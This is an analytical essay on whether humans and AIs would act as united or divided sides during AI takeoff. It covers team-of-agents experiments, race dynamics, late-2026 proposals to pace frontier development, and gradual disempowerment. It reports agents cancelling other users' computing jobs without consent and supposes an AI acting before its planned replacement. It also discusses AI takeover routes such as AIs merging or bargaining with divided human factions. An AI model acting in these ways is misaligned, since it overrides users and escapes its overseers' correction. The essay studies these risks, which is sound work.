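So far, no project has stayed far ahead for long. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist compares the leading developers on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it took the lead. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had simply caught up with the same training methods, in which case METR may have given AI too much credit for the speed-up. This explanation supports Hanson on locality, because a major innovation would have reached a rival in time for the rival to take the lead.

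Smaller developers benefit as well. Chan and colleagues cite Edwards and Emberson's May 2026 finding that the best downloadable models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. But few companies can afford to train a leading model. Innovations may spread quickly among those companies while most of the world contributes mainly as customers, suppliers and writers of the text used to train the models.

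Developers also have stronger reasons for secrecy as their discoveries become more valuable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledged that publishing the loss figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic was more guarded about its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

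A small lead today could also become much more important. At the current rate, time horizons slightly more than double in four months. If progress became ten times as fast, a rival still four months behind would be behind by more than three years of progress at today's rate. Followers could use AI to catch up faster. But companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so the four-month gap between public models may understate how far ahead the leaders are.

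## What changes if neither humanity nor AI acts as one

A four-month lead is a much smaller advantage if everyone who is behind can join forces against the leader. Many takeoff stories leave this out by setting "humanity" against "the AI", as if each had a single will. Humanity has no general procedure for forming a single will, and AIs may not have one either.

### Four combinations

A side counts as united here if its members pursue shared goals consistently enough that outsiders can't play them off against one another. The table applies to a future in which AIs are at least as capable as people.

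| | United AIs | Divided AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **United humans** | People keep power if they limit the AIs early. If they fail, the AIs take over quickly. | People keep power longest, because they can slow development and use some AIs to check others. |
| **Divided humans** | The AIs gain power quickly, because they can bargain with each human faction separately. | Power goes to whichever groups of people and AIs compete best. Nobody controls the pace, and most people may lose influence gradually. |

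The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows that a divided side can still win if its opponents are more divided. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, far too few to defeat the Aztec Empire on their own. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside him, smallpox killed many of the defenders, and the capital fell in 1521. The Spaniards also fought each other during the conquest. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent an army to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited its soldiers.

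### Would AIs act together?

The simplest reason to expect AIs to act as one is that a company can run millions of copies of one model. If training has given the model a goal for the world, every copy aims for the same outcome and can expect the others to do so too. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave further reasons in a December 2025 talk. AIs might exchange internal states directly instead of putting thoughts into words, inspect one another's thinking for deceit, and remember every past betrayal.

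AIs with different goals might even merge. A commenter on the talk imagines one AI that wants paperclips and has 99% of the bargaining power, and another that wants staples and has 1%. They could combine into a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both might prefer that to a fight.

But copies want the same outcome only if their goals don't refer to themselves. Two copies of a selfish person would each want the last seat in a lifeboat for itself. Copies can also have different employers, as when one copy of a model negotiates for the buyer of a house and another for the seller. And rival companies train different models and have good reason not to let competitors inspect them.

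Thinking alike can even make it harder to work together, because identical agents need something to make them differ before they can divide up the work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents choosing between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. If all nine choose the larger service, they complete six jobs instead of eight. If each chooses at random with the best possible odds, they complete 7.4 on average. In two of the models tested, groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, though they chose each service about as often in both cases.

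### Teams with a shared goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

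No program could meet both the safety and cost targets, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100, or $1,445.

Teams usually chose less safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. When the task was to build a news recommender that balanced readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

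Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to act on something that each would have dealt with alone. Each programmer was responsible for one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it would miss patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. Averaged across models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases. The difference fell to 4 points after allowing for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation is weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

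Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Group chat helped only sometimes. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anybody's code. So the teams had failed because of how they were organised. This simple remedy is good news for companies that want safe teams, but it also suggests that divided AIs could become united quite easily.

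### Agents with different users

The agents in those teams all worked for the same employer. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that served different people who had to share something. They ran up to five models through 77 scenarios in four settings, comparing one coordinator for all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

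| What the users shared | Opus 5: one coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue of software fixes before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's appointment calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

These agents could send messages, but when they couldn't, teams sharing the computing budget achieved only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the remaining setting, personal assistants placed group orders or made group bookings, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

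Some of the failures look like diffusion of responsibility again. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In clinic scenarios, facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where an urgent patient missed the deadline, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the facts but did not act on them.

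Other failures look more like conflict. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, even though all the agents in a team were copies of one model. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually had better results overall, perhaps because someone was setting priorities.

Better rules helped here too, but each setting needed different ones. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when a team leader ranked the computing jobs by value. At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to use information from any caller raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. For group orders, appointing a leader did little, but many more attempts succeeded when the software stopped agents from paying before they had read their messages.

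Neither study supports the idea that copies of a model automatically act as one. But the agents were trying to do their jobs, not to gain power, so the results are much weaker evidence about AIs that have strong goals of their own and a reason to organise.

### Racing and striking first

People who compete to build AI can end up taking risks that none of them wants. Suppose two companies are equally close to building a very powerful AI. The winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Each company can either be careful or rush.

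| | Chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50% each | 5% | 47.5 each |
| One rushes | 90% for the one that rushes | 20% | 72 for the one that rushes, 8 for the other |
| Both rush | 50% each | 30% | 35 each |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and each can expect 35 instead of the 47.5 it could expect if both were careful. Now suppose the loser gets 80, because it trusts the winner to share the benefits. If both are careful, each can expect 85.5, while a company that rushed alone could expect only 78.4. If the other company rushes, a careful company can expect 65.6 and a rushing one 63. Being careful is now better whatever the other company does, though the technology is just as dangerous. How hard people race therefore depends on how bad they think it would be for a rival to win.

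Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a similar conclusion with a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They also found that risk can rise when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up.

Governments may have a reason to go further and attack. A country that expects a rival's AI to become unbeatable is like Fearon's declining power, and may want to sabotage the rival's data centres while it still can. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of such sabotage could deter states from trying to dominate the world with AI. But deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly how advanced the other's AI is, and a mistaken guess could start a war.

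An AI could face the same pressure. If it has goals its developers would remove, and they plan to replace it next month, it may have to act before then or not at all, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

### The attempts of late 2026

By September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted AI development to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make the risks worse.

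On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise only as developers showed that their safeguards were good enough. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if outsiders can judge them.

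OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had already suggested basing common limits partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 4 December Kaplan replied for Anthropic, published its loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that companies could easily game a limit on loss, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. For example, a company could stop just short of the limit and then make the model much more capable in later training.

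Anthropic has also decided on its own to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could become longer. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

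Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If dangerous AI is six model generations away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days. But a company acting alone has little room to do more, because a long delay would let a rival take the lead.

The same problem arises between countries. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, the two countries would probably need an agreement. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build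 the technology first.

An earlier agreement between governments was broader but vaguer. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on the risks, but they set no limits on what anyone could build.

Rival companies cooperated a little in late 2026, but none of these steps commits a company to a limit that somebody else can enforce, the way the Montreal Protocol does for countries. For now, humanity looks divided on AI but still capable of cooperation.

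### Safety through law, trade and checks

Some writers think a divided world could be safe. In a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing laws with robots than sharing values. Younger people don't seize the savings of the retired, even though they could, partly because doing so would threaten the laws that protect their own property. Robots that relied on the same laws would have a similar reason to leave people's property alone. The Foresight Institute's plan to bring AIs into a system of voluntary cooperation also depends on AIs gaining more from trade than from force.

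Evans and colleagues propose what they call institutional alignment. AIs are usually trained by having people rate their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and argue that it can't work for billions of agents. They would put as much effort into building institutions for AIs as into building the AIs. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether risk assessments by another branch of government were constitutional. People would hold some of the roles in these institutions.

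The experiments with AI teams partly support this, since the same models behaved differently when they had clear roles. But agents that reviewed one another's work did not reliably make the sepsis program safer. An auditor may miss the same problems as the system it audits if it is a copy of that system, and it may not help much if it has no power to change anything.

Hanson's argument also faces the serious historical objection that powerful groups can respect one another's legal rights while violating those of people they no longer need. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The federal government drove most of the Cherokee out in 1838 anyway, and property law kept working well enough for the settlers who took their land.

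### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to nearly everybody without any AI seizing power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to object.

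Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 20% from taxes on companies that run AIs. A general strike would threaten most of its revenue. If automation reverses the shares, a strike costs the government much less, and a threat by the companies to leave becomes much more serious. The companies can then use that threat to seek favorable laws, which make them richer and more influential. This is roughly the reverse of the history Tilly describes, in which rulers conceded rights to people whose taxes they needed.

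Making each AI obedient wouldn't necessarily prevent this. An AI that faithfully serves its company will still help the company replace its staff, and a company that refuses to replace them may lose to one that does. The process also doesn't require AIs to be united, since competition between divided AIs and divided humans could drive it.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison, because their governments also rely less on taxing citizens. Many of them are authoritarian, but Norway shows that people can keep control of a state that doesn't need much of their income. However, Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and Norwegians still staff its police and army. Democracies might therefore preserve people's influence if they secure it before automation goes far, for example by giving citizens part ownership of AI companies. This would be much harder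 once the companies had more bargaining power than voters.

### Does competition preserve human values?

Alexander feared that fierce competition would eliminate everything people value. Millidge replied that fierce competition produced those values. Affection helps animals cooperate, curiosity helps them explore, and anger helps them punish cheats. Competition doesn't make everything alike either. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean but remain enormously varied. When one species becomes common, others evolve ways to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage.

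Human values needed particular conditions, though, and Millidge doubted that all of them would hold for AIs. Cooperation is more valuable when nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else, when both sides can gain, and when they will meet again and remember what happened. Moral rules are useful partly because people can't work out the consequences of every theft or lie. An AI that could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it might cooperate for centuries without anything like a conscience.

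He also thought cooperation between AIs might go too far. A pharaoh couldn't conquer the world partly because his generals might rebel and his officials might keep the taxes. An AI could send copies of itself instead of generals and officials, so the usual limits on the size of an empire might disappear. Many competing AIs could then merge into one "super-mind".

Several commenters on the talk objected that AIs could be loyal and fair to one another without including humans. One pointed to how people have treated other animals. Another observed that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. These objections are convincing, because human cooperation evolved between people of roughly equal strength and has done very little for other animals.

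Millidge admitted that he had no good answers, but made two suggestions. One is to make as many AIs as possible care about people, so that they would have the motive and the numbers to stop any that didn't. The other is to connect human brains directly to computers, so that people could take part in an AI society at its speed. The first is more practical, since developers already train AIs to care about people, but it fails if the same training flaw affects most AIs.
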